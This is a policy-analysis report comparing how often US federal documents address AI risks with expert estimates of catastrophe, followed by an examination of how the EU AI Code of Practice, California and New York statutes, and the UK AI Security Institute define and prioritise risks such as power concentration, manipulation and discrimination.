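Counts of policy documents show what officials and legislators wrote about, not what the law requires. A failed bill counts as much as a statute, and a section of a flood-forecasting law that lists AI as a possible research topic counts as much as a major executive order. This weakness is tolerable for the gap claim, since a failed bill still shows that somebody thought the subject worth raising, but it would be serious in any argument about how well the law protects people.

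For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it give it good coverage. Only four risks appear in more than 30% of the documents. These are security flaws in AI systems (332 documents), governance failure (267), lack of capability or robustness (261) and competitive dynamics (251), meaning a race between companies or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

### How dangerous 272 experts thought each risk was

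The ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their ratings. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Most members rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

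Each expert rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

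Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. There are good reasons not to treat these very high figures as forecasts. Specialists in a danger tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than forecasters with a proven record do, and those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

The claim of a gap depends more on the order of the risks than on how high the figures are, and a bias that raised every figure equally would not change the order. A more serious problem is that different people rated different risks, so an especially anxious group of specialists could push its own subject up the list. One question avoids this problem because all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the panel, and power centralisation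 came second, with 23.5%. The high rating for power centralisation therefore doesn't depend only on the people who study it.

### The two measures side by side

The table combines the document counts with the panel's ratings. "Dangerous capabilities" means that AI systems have abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm in any way, including by accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI for weapons or cyberattacks.

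| Risk | Documents that mention it (of 684) | Documents with good coverage | Experts' chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 48 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 | 18.0% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | about 17% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 | 12.8% |
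| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | over 10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 36 | 7 | over 10% |

The experts rated power centralisation three percentage points less likely to end in catastrophe than weapons and cyberattacks. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation and 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks), so the panel in effect considered the two about equally likely to do so. Yet weapons and cyberattacks appear in more than five times as many federal documents, and 48 documents cover them well, compared with one for power centralisation.

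An appendix to Hung and colleagues' study swaps the definitions of weapons and fraud. If the scoring had the same error, weapons would have 160 mentions and 62 documents with good coverage, which would make the contrast sharper.

The MIT list has no separate entry for gradual disempowerment, whose parts fall under several headings. Devaluation of human effort, which includes AI making human skill and creative work less valued, appears in 16 documents and gets good coverage in none. Loss of human agency and autonomy, which includes handing key decisions to AI, has 64 mentions and gets good coverage in 16 documents, less than a tenth of the total.

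These figures support the gap claim for concentration of power, but not for structural risks in general. Competitive dynamics, a clearly structural risk, is one of the four most frequently mentioned, and governance failure gets good coverage in 107 documents, more than any other risk. The documents also neglect some risks that concern the behaviour of a model. For example, the risk of an AI system pursuing its own goals against its designers' wishes appears in only 38 documents, despite a rating of about 17%.

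The chance that a risk leads to catastrophe also doesn't determine how many documents should address it, and one well-drafted statute on market power might do more than 50 bills about weapons. Hung and colleagues compared their counts with a different part of the expert survey, on how vulnerable each sector of the economy is, rather than with these ratings of catastrophe. The two sources also differ in place and time, since the experts were judging worldwide danger in late 2025 and some of the American documents date from 2020, when far fewer people were thinking about these risks.

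The ratings may themselves be somewhat biased towards what can be measured. The Delphi researchers warn that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easy to quantify, and that people may find it easier to imagine a security disaster becoming catastrophic than a gradual social change doing so. Their scale also places "authoritarian lock-in" alongside a million deaths, though they suggest that more than 100 million might be a closer equivalent. These problems would make the panel's figures too low for structural risks, so the real gap would be wider than the table suggests.

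The financial threshold could have the opposite effect. A loss of $100 billion is roughly 0.1% of the world's annual output, and a change in wages or market power could cost that much without anyone calling it a catastrophe. An expert who gave power centralisation an 18% chance might have been imagining a permanent dictatorship or a monopoly that caused large financial losses. The published averages don't separate the two, which limits their use as evidence about lock-in.

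### Does measurability explain the pattern?

Neither study scored the 24 risks for how easily people can measure them. The sorting below is this report's own and relies on common knowledge about which statistics exist. Someone else might reasonably sort a few of the risks differently.

Measurability doesn't seem to decide what officials write about, since some risks with good statistics get little coverage. Only 38 documents mention the environmental harm that AI causes, and two cover it well, even though utilities meter electricity and there are established methods for estimating the emissions from it. Inequality and unemployment are mentioned in 36 documents and covered well in seven, although governments have published figures on jobs and incomes for decades. By contrast, 251 documents mention competitive dynamics, although there is no accepted scale for the pressure that makes a developer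 cut corners.

Supporters of the cause claim could reply that the official statistics measure the wrong thing, because they record unemployment but not how much of it AI caused. For example, Bank of Korea research cited in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of the lost jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. The figures come from administrative records and are about as precise as labour statistics get, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of AI from other influences, such as changes in how firms hire.

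If a risk counts as measurable only when someone can trace the harm to AI, then inequality and unemployment are hard to measure, and the small number of policy documents that cover them is consistent with the claim that measurability causes risks to get more policy attention. Environmental harm is harder to explain this way, because a data centre's electricity use can be metered and attributed to the centre's owner.

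The count for competitive dynamics might also be too high. American documents about AI often urge the country to stay ahead of its rivals, and a language model could misclassify these passages as discussions of the dangers of racing. The scoring rules were meant to exclude them, but a trial on six documents is too small to show how often the model followed the rules.

A more careful version of the causal claim is that officials will mention almost any risk but write procedures only for those they can test. Competitive dynamics fits this version fairly well, since only 16% of the documents that mention it give it good coverage. Other risks fit it badly. Governance failure gets good coverage in 40% of the documents that mention it, and lack of transparency or interpretability (people being unable to explain how a system reaches its decisions) in 44%, though neither has an agreed measure. The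 figure is only 22% for security flaws in AI systems, which a tester can demonstrate by breaking in, and 5% for environmental harm.

These percentages are unreliable for the least mentioned risks; one more document with good coverage would double the figure for power centralisation. But governance failure and security flaws each appear in hundreds of documents, and if measurability drove coverage, their positions should be reversed. Measurability may explain some of the pattern in federal documents, but other influences seem to matter more.

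### Templates, conflict and existing law

Hung and colleagues suggest several reasons for the uneven coverage, though they didn't design the study to test them. One is that officials write more readily about a risk when they already have a regulatory template for it. Privacy (184 mentions) and system security both belong to established fields of regulation. Multi-agent risks, which arise when many AI systems interact, have no such template. Nine documents mention them, and one covers them well.

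Hung and colleagues also point to conflict over who gains and who loses. Power centralisation, inequality, the devaluation of human effort and environmental harm all raise questions of distribution on which interested parties are unlikely to agree. The MIT list puts competitive dynamics and governance failure in the same category, but Hung and colleagues regard them as closer to the safety of AI systems and less concerned with distribution, which would explain why officials mention them so much more often.

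Another suggestion, which is a form of the cause claim, is that some harms are technically or conceptually hard to monitor. Gaps tend to appear where harm is indirect, builds up slowly or is nobody's clear responsibility. This reason overlaps with the one about conflict, because a risk that affects many people in different ways is harder both to assess and to agree on.

Of these explanations, conflict best accounts for environmental harm and inequality, the two cases that fit the cause claim least well. It is less useful for multi-agent risks, where it isn't obvious who would lose from a rule. It also doesn't explain discrimination well. How to treat different groups fairly is a question of distribution as contested as any other, but 87 documents mention unfair discrimination by AI and 37 of them cover it well. American law has dealt with discrimination for decades, so officials may be able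 to write detailed rules even on a divisive subject when they have existing law as a template.

By that reasoning, environmental harm should also appear often in the documents, because environmental law is old and extensive. Perhaps officials felt that it already covered data centres and saw no need to repeat it in documents about AI. AGORA can't confirm or rule this out, because it generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without mentioning it.

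The figures for sectors of the economy suggest that this omission matters. Hung and colleagues compared how vulnerable the experts thought each sector was to a risk with how often documents about that risk mention the sector. For each pair of sector and risk, they calculated

divergence = (v − 1) / 4 − s

where v is the experts' rating of the sector's vulnerability, from 1 to 5, and s is the share of documents on the risk that also mention the sector. The first part converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a sector has the top rating of 5 and appears in 20% of the documents on a risk, which is roughly where finance stands on fraud. Its divergence is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. To get one score per sector, Hung and colleagues squared the 24 divergences, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight.

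Almost every sector looks under-covered on this measure, because experts rate most sectors as fairly vulnerable and no sector appears in every document. Hung and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank sectors. Finance and insurance rank worst. The median expert considered the sector extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but it appears in fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad family of risks. Health care also has a large gap when the calculation includes depth of coverage.

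Finance and health care already have extensive regulation of their own, which AGORA mostly doesn't record. This is a better explanation for their low counts than a lack of numbers, at least in finance, where banks report to their supervisors in great detail. Hung and colleagues also make this point, but note that AI may bring problems that the older rules don't cover. The same could be true of power centralisation, if officials are dealing with it through antitrust work that AGORA doesn't record.

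Federal documents mention national security more than any other sector, with 415 mentions and 282 documents with good coverage. Public administration is close behind, with 392 mentions and 269 documents. The high count for national security fits the idea that a security framing attracts attention, but public administration has little of the same urgency. The simplest reading is that the federal government writes mainly about what its own agencies should do.

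### What experts recommend

Officials might favour testing because experts told them that it works. The Delphi results can't show this directly, because nobody asked the panel which measures they would choose. Uuk and colleagues did ask 76 experts that question in an earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which listed 27 measures. Three stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having third parties audit models before release, and assessing risks before release.

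Two of these three take place before a model reaches the public, and critics complain about much the same emphasis in governments. An official who followed this advice would have chosen tests because experts recommended them, which is a better reason than that tests produce numbers. However, the survey asked about critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Concentration of power was not a separate category, so the results show little about what these experts would have recommended for it.

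The Delphi panel's second scenario roughly indicates whether experts think structural risks are treatable. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. For power centralisation it fell from 18% to 11%, and for weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%. So the experts expected ordinary, affordable policy to help with structural risks too, although they didn't say which policies they had in mind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cautions that higher starting figures had more room to fall, so the size of a drop is an imperfect measure of how treatable a risk is.

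Power centralisation, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment were all still above 10% after mitigation. Three of these five risks are among those that federal documents mention least.

### Rules in twenty middle powers

The United States hosts many of the leading AI companies, which might make its policies unusual. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied places that have no developer of the most advanced models but still have some influence over how people use them. The sample includes Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the European Union. They read the original texts up to 30 July 2026 and recorded individual provisions, so they could distinguish a binding duty from a sentence in a strategy paper. They also recorded a confirmed absence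 when a completed search found nothing.

The count covers four kinds of provision: duties to assess systemic risk, arrangements for evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibitions, and duties to report serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these areas. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models have the power to act on their findings.

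This complicates the critics' claim that governments adopt whatever they can test. These governments have taken an interest in testing, but most have not required it. They also prohibit uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as they prohibit capabilities, although evaluations measure capabilities. Legislators can ban a harmful use without a capability score, and they have been forbidding conduct for centuries.

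Existing institutions seem to have shaped these rules more than available measurements did. Four in five of the bodies that govern general-purpose AI had their mandates before it existed, and incident-reporting duties mostly use channels built for other purposes. As a result, the duties usually apply to organisations those bodies already supervised, such as platforms and regulated firms, and seldom to the companies that build the models. This fits Hung and colleagues' point about templates. It also suggests that it would be hard to get a rule for a structural risk outside every existing mandate, even if an excellent index measured it.

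Schwab and colleagues allowed for structural risk in their coding. A provision about market structure, such as dependence on a few suppliers of models or computing power, counts as systemic risk assessment if it meets three conditions. The risk must be able to impair all or part of a sector, with potentially serious consequences for the real economy. It must come from general-purpose AI and not from the market's structure in general. Finally, the provision must either direct an identified body to assess the risk or keep it under review, or be that body's own standing commitment to do so.

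None of these conditions requires a number. A competition authority told to watch for lock-in among AI suppliers could satisfy them with a written judgement. But the first condition is narrower than it looks because it comes from a definition of systemic risk in banking. Suppose a company used AI to gain lasting influence over a parliament without disrupting any industry. A duty to watch for this would fail the market-structure test, even though it concerns the most worrying form of concentrated power. These are the researchers' rules for sorting provisions and do not bind any government, but they show how easily concentration of power turns into a question about economic stability.

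The World Internet Conference handles concentration in a similar way. It cites the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, which found that a few companies supply most of the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI. It places this finding under risks to critical systems, because a failure at one supplier could disrupt many banks at once. Its separate category for structural risks covers jobs, education and people's capacity for independent judgement. Neither category covers who controls the suppliers or what they might do with that control.

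### Readiness in 24 countries

The finding that fewer than 40% of countries have stable testing arrangements comes from the same work. Its assessors rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information available by the end of August 2026.

Sixteen of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and sixteen for identifying and monitoring signs of risk. Only six have them for reporting incidents, and five for controlling how developers deploy a system. Among the groups of indicators, institutions and organisation has the highest share of ratings in the top two tiers, at 51%, compared with 34% for technical safety and evaluation. Most of these governments are stronger at setting up committees than at testing, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply preferred what they could measure. The assessors attribute uneven progress in testing to its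 dependence on specialist teams, accumulated tools and steady funding. High-income countries, which can afford these more easily, score higher on evaluation.

The assessment can't show whether these governments do more about structural risks, because none of its 22 indicators is about ownership, market power or competition policy. It links structural risks to indicators on the boundaries of responsibility, public participation and AI literacy, and capacity building, and it links misuse and catastrophic risks to red teaming and deployment controls.

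Measurability may explain this omission, but the assessors give a different reason for treating structural risks as less urgent. They judge urgency by how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how little time remains to intervene. They therefore recommend long-term monitoring for harms that build up gradually, and rapid response or testing before release for those that spread quickly or would be hard to reverse. They set no numerical thresholds for these judgements. A slow risk will usually seem less urgent by these criteria even if its progress can be measured exactly. The criteria also work badly for lock-in, where the harm may become obvious only after the time to intervene has passed.

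## How the EU Code of Practice and state laws define the risks to assess

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which it links to those models' capabilities. It leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice. The Code had three drafts before the final text, and comparing the four versions shows which risks the drafters added, moved and removed, and sometimes why.

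Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies may rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, but not for any chapter they opt out of. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code over nine months, with comments from hundreds of people in industry, universities and civil society.

### From six risks to four

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) committed signatories to treating six risks as systemic. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published five weeks later, listed five, and the final text lists four.

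| Text | Risks every signatory must assess | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may identify" more |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; large-scale, harmful manipulation; large-scale, illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Signatories "commit to considering" a second list |
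| Third draft, March 2025 | A selected list without discrimination | Fundamental rights risks are optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Signatories "will identify" others by a set process |

The second draft of the EU Code of Practice cut the list of risks from six to five by folding automated AI research into loss of human oversight. It also strengthened the treatment of risks outside the list. The first draft let companies ignore risks to human agency, but the second required companies to consider them, along with the danger that many systems would fail together because they all relied on a few models.

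For structural risks, the changes of wording under each heading matter as much as the headings. The first draft counted "loss of trust in the media, and homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge" as forms of persuasion and manipulation. These are slow cultural changes that can happen without anyone intending them. The second draft replaced them with election interference and coordinated campaigns. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the final Code on systemic risk, defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. If millions of people came to hold much the same opinions because they consulted the same model, the first draft would have covered it, but the final definition probably wouldn't, because nobody would have distorted their beliefs strategically.

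The Code's definition of loss of control is also narrow. It now covers only people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A ministry might be able to switch off every model it uses and still have nobody left who could do the work without them. This would be gradual disempowerment, but it would not meet the Code's definition of loss of control.

### Why discrimination became optional

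The third draft caused the sharpest dispute. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, set out the objections in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The drafters had moved discrimination from the selected list to a group with privacy and other fundamental rights risks. A company had to consider these risks if they were reasonably foreseeable, but was to select them for full assessment only if they were specific to its model's high-impact capabilities.

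That condition comes from the Act, which defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An employer can discriminate with a hiring tool built on a model several years old, so on a strict reading the risk of discrimination isn't specific to the most advanced models. The drafters also argued that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". Those other parts mostly govern finished AI systems, so they place duties on downstream providers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model.

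CDT disputed both reasons. The definition of systemic risk in the Act mentions fundamental rights, and one of the Act's recitals mentions discrimination and privacy. Under the Act, systemic risk also increases with a model's reach, so an ordinary flaw could do far more harm in a model that thousands of products depend on. CDT cited research on dialect in which larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. If so, some discrimination gets worse as models grow, which comes close to meeting the drafters' own condition.

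The drafters' first argument is reasonable, because the words "specific to" have to exclude something. Their reliance on other laws is weaker. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act requires fundamental rights assessments only from public authorities and a limited set of private bodies. A downstream provider has to manage risks that it can reduce through the design of its system, but it may be unable to correct a bias in the underlying model. The draft also gave it little right to information about the training data, so it would have to look for faults without being able to examine their source.

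Existing law has similar gaps on concentration of power. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, applies to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. In March 2025 these included some developers of general-purpose models but not others. Even for gatekeepers, the duties apply to services such as search engines and app stores, and it was unsettled how far they covered a model that a company sold separately.

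### Whether the drafters chose what they could measure

The second draft of the Code contains the most direct evidence that being easy to assess helped a risk get chosen. Its drafters published the considerations they had used to choose the five risks, and two of those considerations concern assessment. One was that a risk could be "meaningfully assessed at the level of model providers", with methods that already existed or could reasonably be developed. The other was established practice, meaning that companies or researchers had already shown that they could assess some aspects of the risk.

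The drafters also looked for harm that would be irreversible or would cascade through society, and lock-in fits both descriptions well. But they looked for speed too, which counts against slow risks such as lock-in. In the first draft, "gradual" and "sudden" were neutral labels for describing a risk. By the second, the ability to cause harm quickly had become a reason for selecting one. In the final text, it remains a characteristic that contributes to a risk being systemic, though a slow risk can still qualify.

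Measurability doesn't explain why discrimination was dropped from the mandatory list while manipulation stayed on it. Researchers had been testing models for bias for years, and Gasser and colleagues' hiring example shows that fairness across groups can be quantified. Manipulation is harder to assess. The legal journal MediaLaws pointed out in its *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* that companies would have wide discretion to decide whether a model's effect on an election amounted to manipulation.

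CDT (2024) had complained of the opposite bias in its comments on the first draft, objecting that the list neglected "evidenced current risks to fundamental rights" in favour of theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood. As the dispute over SB 1047 showed, evidence that a harm is occurring is different from a test of a model's capabilities. A company can test whether its model could help someone build a weapon that doesn't yet exist, but evidence of discrimination accumulates in the records of employers and courts, which the company can't easily see.

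This suggests that structural risks were left out more because of the phrase "at the level of model providers" than because of the word "assessed". The Code places duties on developers, so its drafters looked for risks that a developer could investigate by examining its own model. Even a perfect index of market concentration would fail that condition, because it describes a whole market rather than one model. Better metrics would therefore not have put structural risks on this list unless somebody also found a way to attribute a share of the risk to one model.

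The removal of the performance indicators is further evidence against a simple preference for numbers. The second draft proposed many of them, including the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level and the percentage of commitments for which its safety policy contained procedures, both with a target of 100%. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed them all, said not to expect them in the final version and relied on stronger reporting duties instead. From the first draft onwards, the drafters also wanted to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", which they thought companies might get around.

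The drafters dropped these indicators even though they were easy to collect and compare. The indicators would have been poor measures of safety, since a company with tidy files and a dangerous model could have scored 100%, the kind of result Michael Power's work on auditing would lead us to expect. However, they measured whether companies followed the Code, not how large each risk was. Dropping them shows that the drafters distrusted some compliance metrics, but measurability may still have influenced which risks they chose.

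The final text is also mixed on measurability. The two considerations about assessment no longer appear among the characteristics of a systemic risk, though they had already helped to shape the list of risks. For each of the four mandatory risks, a company must define risk tiers that are based on the model's capabilities and "are measurable". But signatories also accept the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data.

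### What a company must do about democracy and concentrated power

The final text also sets out a procedure for finding risks beyond the four. The company first lists the risks that could come from its model and might be systemic. It must draw on five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also use the text's examples, which include risks to democratic processes, economic security and non-discrimination, and risks from concentration of power.

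The company then examines the nature and sources of each risk on the list. To be systemic, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. Finally, the company decides which risks on the list are systemic risks created by its own model.

If a company identifies concentration of power as a systemic risk under the EU Code of Practice, it must take almost all the same steps as for cyberattack. It must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, gather information, evaluate the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and monitor the model after release. It can't go ahead with the model while the risk is unacceptable. The information may come from interviews, surveys and community consultations as well as technical work, and estimates can be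 in words, such as "moderate". If measurable tiers don't suit the risk, the company may use other criteria to decide what is acceptable, which it can't do for the four mandatory risks.

The Code doesn't exclude a risk for lacking a metric, but a company may not identify the risk in the first place. For example, a developer whose model handled paperwork for most of Europe's ministries would have to conclude that its own commercial success was a danger to society before it put concentration of power on its final list. It would also have to find that the danger came from advanced capabilities. If low prices and long contracts tied the ministries to the model, the risk could fail that condition however dependent they became. A developer may be just as reluctant to find that its model can carry out cyberattacks, but the Code requires it to check for that risk.

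The examples changed during drafting. The final text includes concentration of power, which was missing from the lists of risks in the first two drafts. This is a gain for people worried about structural risks. Both of those drafts mentioned human agency, but the final list of examples does not. Nothing in the list would prompt a company to consider a loss of human agency, though it could still do so under "society as a whole".

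The Code's rules on reporting incidents suit sudden harms better than slow ones. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of fundamental rights. Because discrimination can infringe fundamental rights, it comes back into the Code here, once someone has identified a case. The report must give the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximation. A gradual loss of judgement among a ministry's staff has no obvious start or end date, and no particular day from which the deadline would run.

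The Commission can now check such decisions, using powers described in the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Signatories must keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments and hand it over on request, so the Commission's AI Office could ask a company why it had left concentration of power off its list.

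The people who led the drafting might not want it to spend much time on that question. In a statement published with the final text, they urged the Commission to make clear in its enforcement priorities that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to track where the technology was heading. A unit this stretched is likely to check the four mandatory risks first.

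### Testing for manipulation under the Code

Of the four mandatory risks, harmful manipulation is the closest to a structural risk, since its victims may include a whole electorate. Its inclusion also shows that regulators sometimes require an assessment before anyone has agreed how to do it. The Signatory Taskforce, in which the AI Office meets the companies that signed the Code, took up the subject at its third meeting, after the Code had made the risk mandatory. *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, by the digital policy project CADE, reports that participants discussed how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation, an early step in an assessment, and how to forecast when models would reach higher levels of capability.

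Capability tests can cover only part of this risk. Experiments can measure how far a model shifts people's opinions in a conversation, but the harm the Code describes also depends on who uses the model, how many people they reach and whether the targets notice. Two equally persuasive models could pose very different risks if only one ran inside a popular messaging service. Benchmarks for manipulation are still at an early stage.

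Records of actual use could fill some of the gap. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could support monitoring after release and complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. If companies looked, they might also find slow changes in these records, such as users checking a model's answers less often.

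The meeting also covered marginal-risk clauses in some companies' safety policies, which allow for a change in safety approach if competitors release capable models that may be unsafe. The AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Competitive pressure is a structural cause of risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, and the clauses could let companies use it as an excuse for weaker protection. The AI Office can restrict how companies use the clauses, but that does not remove the competitive pressure.

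### Triggers written as numbers

None of these duties apply until a model qualifies as one with systemic risk. The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. For the language models in common use, a rough formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it would come to 1.2 × 10^25 and be over it. The number of people who use the model doesn't enter the calculation, although the Commission can designate a model below the line and may take its reach into account.

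The Code's lead drafters thought this trigger was becoming less accurate. They had written the chapter assuming that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The threshold had covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but their statement cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or exploring other criteria such as capabilities. They wanted to confine the duties to the most advanced models, so a less capable model with far more users would be even less likely to qualify.

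Test scores can also reduce a company's duties. Under the final text, a company need not arrange outside evaluation of a model for a particular risk if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the model's scores on the relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, within a small margin. The company must also not foresee any materially different way the harm could happen. A large increase in users might count as such a difference, but it would not change the scores, so the company would have to notice it some other way.

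American state laws set numerical thresholds for harm as well as for computing power. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

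New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. Later amendments brought the definition close to California's.

The figures in these laws define the risks precisely without making them measurable. No evaluation can give the probability that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths. Developers have to judge whether such an event is foreseeable, much as they would if the law had referred only to a disaster. Legislators were willing to regulate a danger whose probability nobody could calculate, provided that it would occur as a single identifiable event.

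A hypothetical case shows what this leaves out. Forty public agencies buy the same AI system to recommend decisions on disability benefits. It runs on the model described above, which was trained with 9 × 10^24 operations. Employees sign every decision, but over the years they stop questioning the recommendations. The system wrongly refuses 60,000 people a year, who lose an average of $9,000 each. Their losses total $540 million a year and pass $1 billion before the end of the second year. Over time, more than 50 of the applicants become seriously ill because they can't afford treatment.

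The model's training compute is below the level at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities, and far below California's threshold. More compute wouldn't bring the harm within either regime. The risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, as the EU requires, because an older and simpler model could have made the same recommendations. California requires the losses to come from a single incident, but these would come from tens of thousands of separate decisions. Even if a court treated unpaid benefits as lost property and added the cases together, the harm would still fall outside California's law, because the system hasn't built a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control.

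This harm would be fairly easy to measure. An auditor could re-examine a random sample of refusals and estimate how many were wrong, and the agencies already know how much each applicant would have received. But these definitions exclude this kind of harm, so a better metric would not bring it within their scope. Applicants can usually appeal against a refusal under other law, but each appeal corrects one decision, and the official who hears it has no particular reason to find out that forty agencies are making the same mistake.

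## What safety institutes and AI companies test, and how well the tests work

The EU Code and the state laws require companies to look for certain risks. Staff at a few government institutes and AI companies decide which tests to run, and each test takes money and the time of scarce experts. If there is a preference for measurable risks, it should show in their choices.

### Government institutes and their new names

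Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. In the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), the responsible minister told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned that the narrower approach could leave many harms to people and society unaddressed.

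Measurability is a poor explanation for this change, as it was for the EU Code, since tests for bias already existed. The minister cited security and what the public expected of such a body. The result still looks like the pattern critics describe, with security kept and societal risks dropped.

In 2025, the AI Security Institute also began work on societal resilience, which is much harder to measure. This work concerns what happens as people and organisations adopt AI widely. *Our Research Agenda* lists it as one of six risk domains, alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science (research with both beneficial and harmful uses), criminal misuse, autonomous systems and human influence. The institute planned to combine usage data with interviews, case studies and field observation. It wanted to model risks such as widespread overreliance on AI, threats to economic stability from changes in the labour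 market, and AI agents whose interactions destabilise markets.

Overreliance is close to what Ravindra describes in offices, so the AI Security Institute, a government body, began working on at least part of the problem of gradual disempowerment before there was an agreed metric for it. To explain why it set up the team, the institute cited harms that people could already see, such as chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm and AI tools that were undermining learning in schools. It seems to have given more weight to how visible the harms were than to how easily they could be measured.

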